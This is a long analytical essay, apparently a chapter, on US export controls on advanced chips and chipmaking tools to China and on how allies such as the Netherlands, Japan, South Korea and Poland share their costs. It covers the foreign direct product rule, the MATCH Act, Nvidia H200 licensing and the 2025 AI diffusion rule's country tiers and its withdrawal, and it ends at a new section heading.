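Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from buying or making the most advanced chips, and has asked allied companies to give up some of their best customers. China has been the largest market for chipmaking tools for most of the 2020s, and some of the most important toolmakers are Dutch or Japanese. American allies lost little by refusing to sell to the Soviet Union, because it bought few advanced goods from the West. If the chip policy slows China's military, every ally is safer, including those that gave up nothing, so each would like the others to bear more of the cost.

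### Why US controls need allied help

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers. Its machines coat a silicon disc with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material, and repeat this dozens of times. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the leaders in machines for coating, etching and inspection, but Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with them in coating and etching. If the American companies alone stop selling to China, a Chinese fab can order many of the same kinds of machines from Japan.

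The United States has almost nothing of its own to withhold in lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute is about the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which sharpen the pattern by shining light through a film of water. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the less advanced DUV immersion machines may still go to China if the buyer does not use them for chips of the 14-nanometer generation or newer. Some experts believe these machines can nevertheless make Huawei's Ascend AI processors, which are a generation beyond that limit.

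SK Hynix and Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory used with AI processors, and the American company Micron makes most of the HBM that they don't. Park (2026) concludes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China much without help from the governments that regulate these firms, and argues that it should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs it is asking them to bear.

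### How US law reaches a foreign-made machine

Washington can also act without those governments' consent. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with the help of American technology. It used the rule against Huawei in 2020, applied it to AI chips in October 2022 and extended it to chipmaking tools in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out a test for tools with four questions, which a South Korean company, for example, has to work through to sell an etching machine to a fab in Shanghai.

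1. Is the machine on the list? The rule covers specified types of advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. Does the machine have a link to American technology? Any of three links is enough. The company may have used controlled US technology or software to make it, the plant that made it may itself be a product of US technology, or it may contain a part, such as a chip, that came from such a plant.
3. Does the company know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo? A companion rule covers a wider range of tools if they are for certain blacklisted Chinese companies.
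4. Does the company's country have an exemption?

If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, the company needs an export license from Washington.

The second question excludes almost no modern chipmaking machines, because they all contain chips and the bureau presumes that at least one US tool helped make any chip anywhere. US law usually ignores American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but the 2024 rule removes that allowance for these machines if they contain an American chip. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers. ASML would find that loss very hard to survive, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

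### Tightening the controls, 2022 to 2024

The controls of October 2022 required licenses to send China advanced AI chips and the American tools used to make them. They also restricted what American citizens could do for advanced Chinese fabs, so ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But the foreign direct product rule did not yet cover foreign-made tools, so for several months Chinese fabs could still order tools from Japan and the Netherlands that they could no longer order from American suppliers.

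The Biden administration spent those months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own controls. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some DUV immersion machines in September. Park reports that some Japanese politicians and executives feared the controls would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that relied on Chinese customers. The Dutch government complained about American pressure but adopted the controls and has tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

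Neither country announced any compensation for its lost sales. In Grieco's formula, a state highly sensitive to its partner's gains would have refused such a deal or demanded payment. But the two governments knew that Washington might impose the controls anyway through the foreign direct product rule. Lieshout's point about the consequences of refusing applies here, because by refusing they risked losing the same sales without any say over the terms.

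According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the United States blacklisted another 140 companies and other organizations in December 2024 and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. It exempted more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan, and any other country that adopted equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the exempt governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal authority to control the key tools themselves.

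These exemptions suggest that the United States was motivated more by fear that technology would leak to China than by a wish to hold back allied competitors. A government that wanted to hold back competitors would have hit ASML and Tokyo Electron hardest, since they are the largest foreign toolmakers. The rule instead exempted them and covered South Korea, whose toolmakers are much smaller.

The same package restricted HBM. It covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and the bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. Washington gave Korean memory no exemption like the one for Dutch and Japanese tools, although it allowed some shipments to packaging plants in China run by American or allied companies. Samsung probably lost the most, because SK Hynix already sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. The limit also applied to Micron,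 so Washington was not reserving the Chinese market for an American supplier.

### The Korean plants in China

South Korea's larger problem was the factories its companies had already built in China. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its working memory in Wuxi, and it bought a flash memory plant in Dalian from Intel. All these plants use American tools and spare parts. In October 2022 the United States gave the two companies a one-year exemption from its new licensing rules. In October 2023 it made the exemption indefinite by naming their plants "validated end-users," which could receive most American tools without separate licenses.

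The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. The Commerce Department called it a loophole and pointed out that no American-owned fab had the same privilege. That sounds like a complaint about an ally's relative gain, particularly since Samsung and SK Hynix are Micron's main competitors. But the department also said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, though not to expand or upgrade their technology. At the end of December it granted both companies licenses for 2026.

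Freezing the Chinese plants of Micron's two South Korean rivals at their present size and technology fits a concern about China's chipmaking capacity better than an effort to weaken the companies, since Washington could have weakened them by letting the plants run short of parts. However, the freeze also encourages both companies to build their next factories elsewhere, possibly in the United States. The main change for South Korea was greater dependence on Washington, because its companies had permission with no end date and now need it renewed every year.

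An earlier episode showed more directly that Washington minded what Korean firms might gain. As China prepared to restrict purchases of Micron's chips in 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill the gap. The Korean companies would have lost sales, while Micron's losses would have stayed the same. But Washington also had a reason to make the request that was separate from Korean profits. If China can replace an American supplier at once, it can punish American companies without hurting itself, and it will probably do so again.

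### Who lost sales

Dutch, Japanese and Korean critics of the controls argue that their companies lose Chinese sales while American companies keep theirs or find other buyers. Americans complain that allied companies took the business that American toolmakers had to give up. Evidence for both claims should appear in the companies' accounts. The table uses annual reports to show China's approximate share of each toolmaker's total sales, for fiscal years ending in the year shown.

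| Company | Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 14% | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 28% | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | United States | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | United States | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

Tokyo Electron's financial year ends in March, Lam's and KLA's in June, Applied Materials' in October and ASML's in December, so the columns cover different 12-month periods. A slump in orders from memory makers elsewhere also raised China's share in 2023 and 2024. Even so, all five companies depended more on China in 2024 than in 2022. A House committee investigation found that the five sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, about 66% more than in 2022. Chinese fabs were buying older types of machine, which the controls still allowed, and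 stocking up before the next restrictions.

The allies' complaint about cost is weak for these years. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, partly because it was filling earlier orders it had been too busy to meet. They were still €9.52 billion in 2025, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites ASML's annual report. China's share of sales fell by about 7 percentage points at both ASML and Applied Materials in 2025, by more at Lam and KLA, and by only about 2 at Tokyo Electron. ASML replaced the lost business, and its total sales rose by more than €4 billion that year. The complaint may become stronger, because ASML expects China to provide only about 20% of its sales in 2026. If its total sales stayed at their 2025 level, its sales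 to China would fall by about €3 billion.

The Korean companies also kept their Chinese sales overall. Samsung's sales to China, which include phones and other products as well as chips, rose by more than half in 2024 to about 65 trillion won (nearly $48 billion). SK Hynix sold about 10 trillion won of memory there in 2023, roughly 31% of its revenue. The controls affected HBM, the most profitable new product, and the future of the companies' plants in China more than current income.

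The totals offer little more support for the American complaint. ASML's growth cannot have come from taking American orders, because no American company makes competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron is the better test. If Japan had filled a gap left by American companies, Tokyo Electron's share should have risen while Lam's and KLA's fell. Instead, all three shares dipped in 2023 and rose by 16 to 20 percentage points in 2024.

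However, the totals combine ordinary sales with sales to the advanced fabs that American companies are not allowed to supply, and the American complaint is mainly about those fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in those fabs, including machines the companies could no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to do the same work at fabs that make advanced chips, and they have good reason to resent the difference.

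ChinaTalk's estimate that this servicing in China brings in up to 25% of a company's revenue is probably too high. By Chen's figures, ASML's worldwide service and upgrade business brought in €8.19 billion in 2025, or 25.1% of its sales. China can account for only part of that, and its advanced fabs for even less.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill to end the difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), usually called the MATCH Act, would give countries that make key chipmaking tools 150 days to match U.S. controls on selling and servicing them. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After the deadline, it would have to apply U.S. controls to the tools of any country that had not complied, and refuse all licenses to service machines at listed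 Chinese facilities. It could lift those controls once the ally had adopted its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

The MATCH Act's sponsors gave two reasons for it. In the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Chuck Schumer said that the bill would cut off machines that China desperately needs to build its own chip industry. Senator Pete Ricketts added that having stronger controls on American firms than on allied ones "puts American companies last." If fairness were the only aim, Congress could put the companies on an equal footing at less cost by letting the Americans sell and service more. The bill instead makes the allied companies give up sales too, and it adds restrictions on American tools. If its supporters are willing to restrict American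 firms further, China's progress probably matters more to them than ASML's profits. The companies' sense of unfairness still helps to explain why the bill attracted support.

The allied companies would suffer in different ways. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese etching and coating machines are already nearly good enough to make advanced chips, so Chinese competitors might permanently replace Tokyo Electron. ASML's machines have no comparable Chinese substitute, although engineers in China who now work for ASML might keep the machines already there running for a time. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that tighter limits will only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines sooner.

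Dutch ministers have objected mainly to who makes the decision. The foreign ministry called measures that a country applies outside its own borders "unacceptable between partners." Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that if the bill passed, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it. He was also trying to keep its supporters from attaching it to the annual defense bill and seeking support from other European governments, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Four days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe already had effective controls, that "there is no leakage," and that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed."

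These statements fit fear of dependence, since a government that lets Washington decide what ASML sells to China has less control over ASML's other sales too. They also fit the protection of a domestic industry, because ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company and Sjoerdsma warned that the bill would damage chip industries across Europe. None of them includes a complaint that the United States would gain more than Europe. Offering the Netherlands money would be one way to separate fear of dependence from protection of industry. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version emphasizes "positive incentives" for allies more, and the House text would have officials assess incentives but does not fund any. If a payment ended Dutch opposition, lost sales would have been the main concern. The main concern would have been control over ASML's sales if the Dutch accepted the same restrictions without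 payment once they could write them themselves, as they did in 2023.

An earlier American attempt to impose controls on allies went badly. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less provocative, because negotiations have gone on for years and Europeans regarded the pipeline as a matter of energy security. The distinction is fair, but it depends on allies continuing to see tool sales as ordinary business, and Dutch ministers now describe them as a question of national sovereignty.

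### Nvidia's H200 and the case for restraint

While Congress was pressing allies to restrict their sales to China, the administration had begun letting an American company sell more there. Since 2022, the US default had been to refuse licenses to export high-end AI chips to China. A rule of January 15, 2026 replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor but no longer the company's best, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

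The conditions required an independent American laboratory to test the chips, the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, and the seller to show that no American order would wait longer as a result. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. A parallel 25% tariff gave the US Treasury a share of the proceeds. The rule covered only direct exports from the United States. By default, officials would still refuse a license to send the same chip to China from an allied country.

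The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to memory shipped separately, and different limits apply to memory already inside a processor. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix could therefore sell HBM to the American company Nvidia, which could apply to sell it to a Chinese company as part of an H200. But SK Hynix could not expect a license to sell the same memory to the Chinese company directly. This gave Nvidia the Chinese customer, although SK Hynix was still paid for its memory.

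This could weaken an ally's interest in restraint even if the ally does not care what the United States earns, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that joint controls give the United States and the Netherlands each a security benefit worth 6 and that each loses sales worth 4, so both are 2 better off than with no controls. The United States then resumes chip sales worth 3, and the chips that China receives reduce each ally's security benefit to 3. The United States still gets 3 − 4 + 3 = 2, but the Netherlands gets 3 − 4 = −1, so it would do better with no controls even if k is zero. If k is above zero, the Netherlands is worse off still, because the United States is 3 ahead of it.

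The example assumes that chip sales badly undermine the purpose of the tool controls, which supporters of the MATCH Act would dispute. A chip eventually wears out or becomes obsolete, whereas a chipmaking machine can produce new chips for many years. Senator Andy Kim, one of the sponsors, described controlling chips and controlling the means to make them as separate tasks. On this view, Washington could allow H200 sales to China and still have a consistent reason to block ASML's machine sales there, much as it once shared the F-16 with Japan but withheld some of the source code. Chung disagrees, arguing that chips in a Chinese data center are beyond American control for as long as they last, and that revenue from them does not stop Beijing from trying to replace them.

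Chung's more damaging argument is that allies have less reason to cooperate with controls that Washington will trade away. The Trump administration had also suspended, for one year, a rule extending its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies. In exchange, China suspended limits on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. An ally that gives up sales for common security may find that it has strengthened America's position in a trade negotiation it has no part in. Park makes a similar point about uncertainty over the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for China.

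*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US bureau that runs the controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Permitting the sales may have harmed the American argument more than the chips themselves did. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

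The Netherlands and Japan kept their own controls in place after January, so the H200 rule did not cause the coalition to unravel. On November 17, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia would stop selling the chip in China, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left amid a smuggling investigation. Nine days later, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far," which suggests that anger over those sales was not the main reason for Dutch resistance to the bill. The evidence is limited, because nine days is a short interval and the prospect of the bill passing with the defense budget had made the matter more urgent. But Nvidia's withdrawal did not resolve whether Washington or The Hague decides what ASML may sell, a question Dutch ministers had been raising since the spring.

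## Three tiers of countries: the US chip rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

The controls on chipmaking tools had limited allies' sales to China. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that also restricted what most of the world could buy from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Companies never had to comply with it, because the Trump administration dropped it two days before the deadline. One part of the rule set how large cloud companies had to divide their computing power among countries, which is probably as close as any law has come to regulating relative gains.

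### Who could buy how much

Until then, American companies had needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia and a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf monarchies from October 2023. They had not needed one for Poland or Portugal. The diffusion rule required a license to send the chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

The widest exception covered 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying the chips.

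Nearly all other countries fell into a middle tier, with a cap for each. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared this to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War, and listed India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among the countries in this tier. The rule offered the Emirates, which already needed licenses, approval up to a known limit, but it only added restrictions for Poland, which had not needed them.

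The bureau set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives the GPU counts in press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

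| Buyer in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, no license needed | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each calendar year |
| All ordinary licenses for one country | 790 million | 50,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 2025 to 2027 in total |
| One approved company in one country | 633 million, rising to 5.06 billion | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Early 2025 to 2027 |

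The regulation set a single cumulative cap for 2025 to 2027, so a country could have about 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2027, not the 150,000 that an annual cap would have allowed. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count, and a chip that failed or left the country freed up room for another. Press reports differed on whether the cap renewed every year. One line in the rule's preamble mentions chips licensed "in a given calendar year," which suggests an annual cap. The small-order allowance did renew each January, which may also explain some of the confusion.

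A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States (White House, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A company could also win approval by meeting strict security standards, provided its government had an arrangement with Washington. An approved company's purchases would not count against the country's cap, and several companies in one country could qualify. One approved Polish company could therefore have owned more than six times as many GPUs by 2027 as all of Poland's unapproved buyers together.

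The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporting the weights of a closed model, one whose developer has not published them, would require a license if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The bureau intended to refuse applications for companies based outside the United States and the 18 places, while companies based inside them could store weights nearly anywhere if the site was secure. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open one, because a model at least as good was already public.

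This control applied even to models that no American had built. If a French company trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, US export law applied to the weights. The company would not have needed a license because France was on the favored list, but the US government could change the list. People abroad who only used a model over the internet faced no new limits. The first US export control on a running model came in June 2026.

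### A rule about shares

A cloud company from the United States or one of the favored places could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. These sites did not count against the host country's cap. In return, the company had to accept limits on where it kept its AI computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries:

- At most 25% could be outside the favored places and the United States.
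- At most 7% could be in any one country outside them.
- For an American company, at most 50% could be outside the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owns the equivalent of 1 million H100s and wants to expand in Poland.

| | Company owns 1 million GPUs | Company owns 1.5 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest it must keep in the United States | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Most it may place in the whole middle tier | 250,000 | 375,000 |
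| Most it may place in Poland | 70,000 | 105,000 |

If the company already has 70,000 GPUs in Poland and a Polish customer wants 35,000 more, it can install them only if it owns at least 1.5 million in total (105,000 ÷ 0.07). It therefore has to add 465,000 GPUs in other countries. If it began with only the required half in the United States, 250,000 of those would have to go there. Once the company reaches the limit, each additional GPU in Poland requires about 13 elsewhere, and it must always have at least seven in the United States for each one in Poland.

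Under the rule, such a company could place any number of GPUs in Poland as long as it kept at least seven times as many in the United States. If each GPU brings its host country the same gain, the rule limits the ratio of Poland's gain to the American gain. A government with k at zero would not want such a limit for its own sake, and would let the company build wherever it was most profitable.

Fear of leakage does not explain the shares very well. Building a data center in Virginia does not make the owner's chips in Warsaw any harder to steal or divert. The rule dealt with theft directly, by requiring guards, vetted staff, server rooms without windows and a count of chips twice a year. The 50% limit is especially hard to explain this way, because it applied to an American company's sites in Britain and Japan, which the bureau had placed on its list of low-risk destinations. The bureau did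 warn, however, that some risk exists even in an ally with strong export controls.

A better defense is that the danger from a diverted cluster of chips depends on whether it can train a frontier model, and the size needed for that increases every year. A fixed number would soon be out of date, while a percentage grows with the industry. The bureau similarly based the allowances for approved middle-tier companies on the size of cluster it expected to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. This is a reasonable argument for the 7% limit, but it does not explain why an American company had to keep half its chips in the United States even if the rest were in Canada.

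The rule's preamble argues that national security requires the United States to keep its technological lead in AI, and that the clusters used to train the most advanced models should be in places with little risk of diversion or misuse. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the aim as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. A lead is a relative goal by definition, but the preamble focuses mainly on China as the rival.

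Leverage may also have mattered. A government that hosts a large share of an American company's chips can tax them, delay permits or threaten to seize the chips, and Washington would have to take its wishes more seriously. As Grieco's critics would point out, a state could care about this leverage because it affects its own future gains, without minding the host's prosperity. Data centers also bring construction work and tax revenue, so some Americans had an economic interest in keeping them at home.

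It is also unclear whether the United States would have given up much to hold its friends back, which is the test of a k above zero. For the company in the example, 7% came to 70,000 GPUs, more than the cap for all of Poland's ordinary buyers combined, and American companies were unlikely to want that many in Poland soon. The Gulf monarchies had the money and electricity to attract that many, so the 7% limit makes much more sense as a precaution against one of them becoming a second center of AI than as a way to hold back Europe.

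### The arguments over the list

The strongest evidence for the middle tier came from press reports, which the bureau considered credible, that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. A cap limits how many chips Chinese companies can get this way through any one country. It also gives buyers a reason to meet the security standards, since only approved companies could exceed it by much.

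Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that American companies disagreed about the rule. Nvidia opposed it, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that it would push customers in the middle tier toward Chinese suppliers. Anthropic supported it and asked for a lower limit on unlicensed orders. Nvidia stood to lose sales, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with foreign developers, so the two companies' positions fit their commercial interests fairly well. But Smith's argument does not depend on his motive. The rule gave no allowance for any year after 2027, and a country that cannot be sure of getting American chips in 2028 has a reason to try Huawei's now.

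The choice of the 18 places is harder to defend than the idea of a cap. The bureau's two criteria were that a government had measures against diversion and that the country's companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The bureau did not explain how any particular country met or failed them.

The December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools exempted Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, among other countries, because of their own export controls, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. Six weeks later, the January rule put South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier and left out Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. A rule about data centers calls for a different judgment from a rule about toolmakers, but weak export controls would be a strange reason to keep Poland out of the top tier when its controls had been good enough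 in December.

Importance to the chip industry explains why some countries are on the list. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all supply something the United States cannot easily replace, and Washington needed their cooperation on other controls, which would have given them bargaining power. But this does not explain New Zealand's inclusion, and no single explanation seems to fit the whole list.

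### Poland, Portugal and Switzerland

The favored list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, the Baltic states, Austria, Greece and Portugal. Chips normally move freely inside the EU's single market, but under the rule a German company would have needed US permission to sell its spare GPUs to a Polish one. A Polish company could not have used the exception even for its office in Berlin, because eligibility depended on where the parent company was based.

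On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the limits on "selected EU Member States." They described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk," and argued that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. The European Parliament debated the restrictions in February 2025 under a title that called them a challenge to European AI development and economic resilience. Neither the statement nor the title contains an objection to how much the United States would have. The Commission wanted all member states to have access, and it tried to persuade Washington by appealing to American gains, which suggests that it did not resent them.

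The cap could soon have had practical effects in Portugal, which helped found NATO in 1949 and is far from any obvious smuggling route to China. In October 2025, after the rule's withdrawal, the British cloud company Nscale agreed to provide Microsoft with about 12,600 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs at a data center in Sines, Portugal. Each GB300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100, so the chips total about 756 million, or 96% of what the rule would have allowed Portugal through 2027. Nscale could have applied for the approval open to companies from favored countries, but the 7% limit would then have required it to own about 180,000 such chips before it could install 12,600 in Portugal.

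The cap was less of a threat to Switzerland in the short run. Its national supercomputer, Alps, in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, but none would have counted toward the cap because they arrived before 2025. A second machine of the same size would have used about a fifth of it. Switzerland has no defense treaty with the United States, so it could not appeal to an alliance, but Swiss officials also asked Washington to reconsider. They had a large research sector to protect and could not know what the limit would be after 2027.

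Poland is the most useful case for distinguishing the loss of chips from the loss of rank. It was using fewer than 5,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of its cap, and those would not have counted toward the cap. Its small buyers could each order 1,700 more without a license, and American cloud companies could build there under their own approvals. Although Poland was not about to run out of chips, its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, protested at once.

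Polish ministers wanted to be in the top tier more than they wanted the extra GPUs that a doubled cap would have allowed. They had a military reason to care about their tier, because Poland spends a larger share of its income on defense than any other NATO member and depends on American help against Russia. A US document that classed Poland with non-allies and left it off a list of trustworthy destinations was therefore bad news about the alliance, whatever its effect on the supply of GPUs. The worry about leakage had some basis in this region, since Poland and the Baltic states border Russia or Belarus and smugglers have moved sanctioned goods across those borders, but the bureau did not make that argument in public.

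The cap would also have put Poland at a disadvantage in attracting large data centers, since a company choosing between Berlin and Warsaw would have preferred Berlin, which had no cap. In the same month as the Parliament's debate, the Commission proposed AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Poland and the Baltic states later bid together to host one. Even if those chips were only H100s, one site would have needed twice Poland's cap. Poland could therefore have hit the limit within a few years, even though it was using under a tenth of its allowance in 2025.

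Poland's objection was partly a concern with relative gains, but the comparison was with Germany and France, much as Snidal's argument about several players would lead one to expect. A Polish government that minded the gap itself would have been as happy to see Germany moved down as to see Poland moved up, but no Polish minister asked for Germany to be moved down. The evidence fits better with a state that feared losing investment and American protection. Those losses would have mattered to Poland even if it had not cared how much AI computing power the United States had.

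### Withdrawal, and the gap it left

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In the announcement, which the research firm Kharon quotes, the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The new administration thus agreed with Nvidia about the harm to innovation and with Poland that rank was part of the harm. It is unclear from the announcement which complaint mattered more.

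A year after the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, the rule was still legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. The department had promised a replacement. In March 2026 it withdrew one draft, which would have tied chip purchases to investment in the United States, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*.

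This half-finished withdrawal seems to have opened a way around the older controls. Since November 2023, a Chinese-owned company had needed a license for advanced AI chips even if it operated in another country, such as Malaysia. Because the diffusion rule required licenses worldwide for the most powerful chips, its drafters narrowed the older clause to cover mainly weaker ones. Once the department stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether any enforceable rule still stopped a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary from buying Nvidia's best chips.

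*The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a chip supply chain source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through the gap. On May 31, 2026, the bureau said in published guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the department had already told it about the requirement by letter. Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap, according to *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026).

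The number comes from one unnamed source, and Nvidia's letter suggests that at least the largest seller knew the requirement still applied. But even 100,000 chips would have been about twice the diffusion rule's cap for Malaysia if they were H100s, and more if they were newer. If the estimate is roughly right, the fear of leakage behind the middle tier was justified for Southeast Asia, though the estimate has no bearing on whether it was justified for Portugal.

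The department finally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), drops the worldwide tiers, the fixed shares and the control on model weights. It restores the pre-2025 license requirements for the Gulf monarchies and several dozen other countries, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to Chinese-owned companies. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that outside data centers would come under much closer scrutiny as a result.

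Most US partners are much better off than under the diffusion rule. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland face no cap on chip imports, and the new restrictions fall mainly where chips are thought to have reached Chinese companies, as one would expect from a government worried about leakage.

In the five added countries, the new license requirement does not apply to companies with American parents, as long as the seller reports the shipment. The diffusion rule had let British, Japanese and French companies seek the same kind of approval to build abroad as American ones, though on terms that kept most of their chips in favored countries. Under the new rule, a Japanese company that wants to fill a data center in Malaysia needs a license, while an American competitor does not. The difference may only reflect that Washington can inspect and punish American companies more easily than Japanese ones,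 but it also gives American cloud companies a head start over allied ones in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centers.

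## Chips in exchange for investment: the Gulf, Japan, Korea and Europe, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department announced the end of the three-tier rule on May 13, 2025, while President Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia. Within days, governments and companies announced plans to send two Gulf monarchies far more AI chips than the rule's country caps would have allowed. Both monarchies promised to invest heavily in the United States. The administration then asked Japan and South Korea for investment in return for lower tariffs, and in early 2026 it considered making investment a condition of the largest chip sales to any country, including allies. Nearly all of these payments went to the United States, which usually gains more from an AI deal than its partner does. Under Grieco's formula, the side that gains more should compensate the side that gains less, so payments would usually go the other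 way.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

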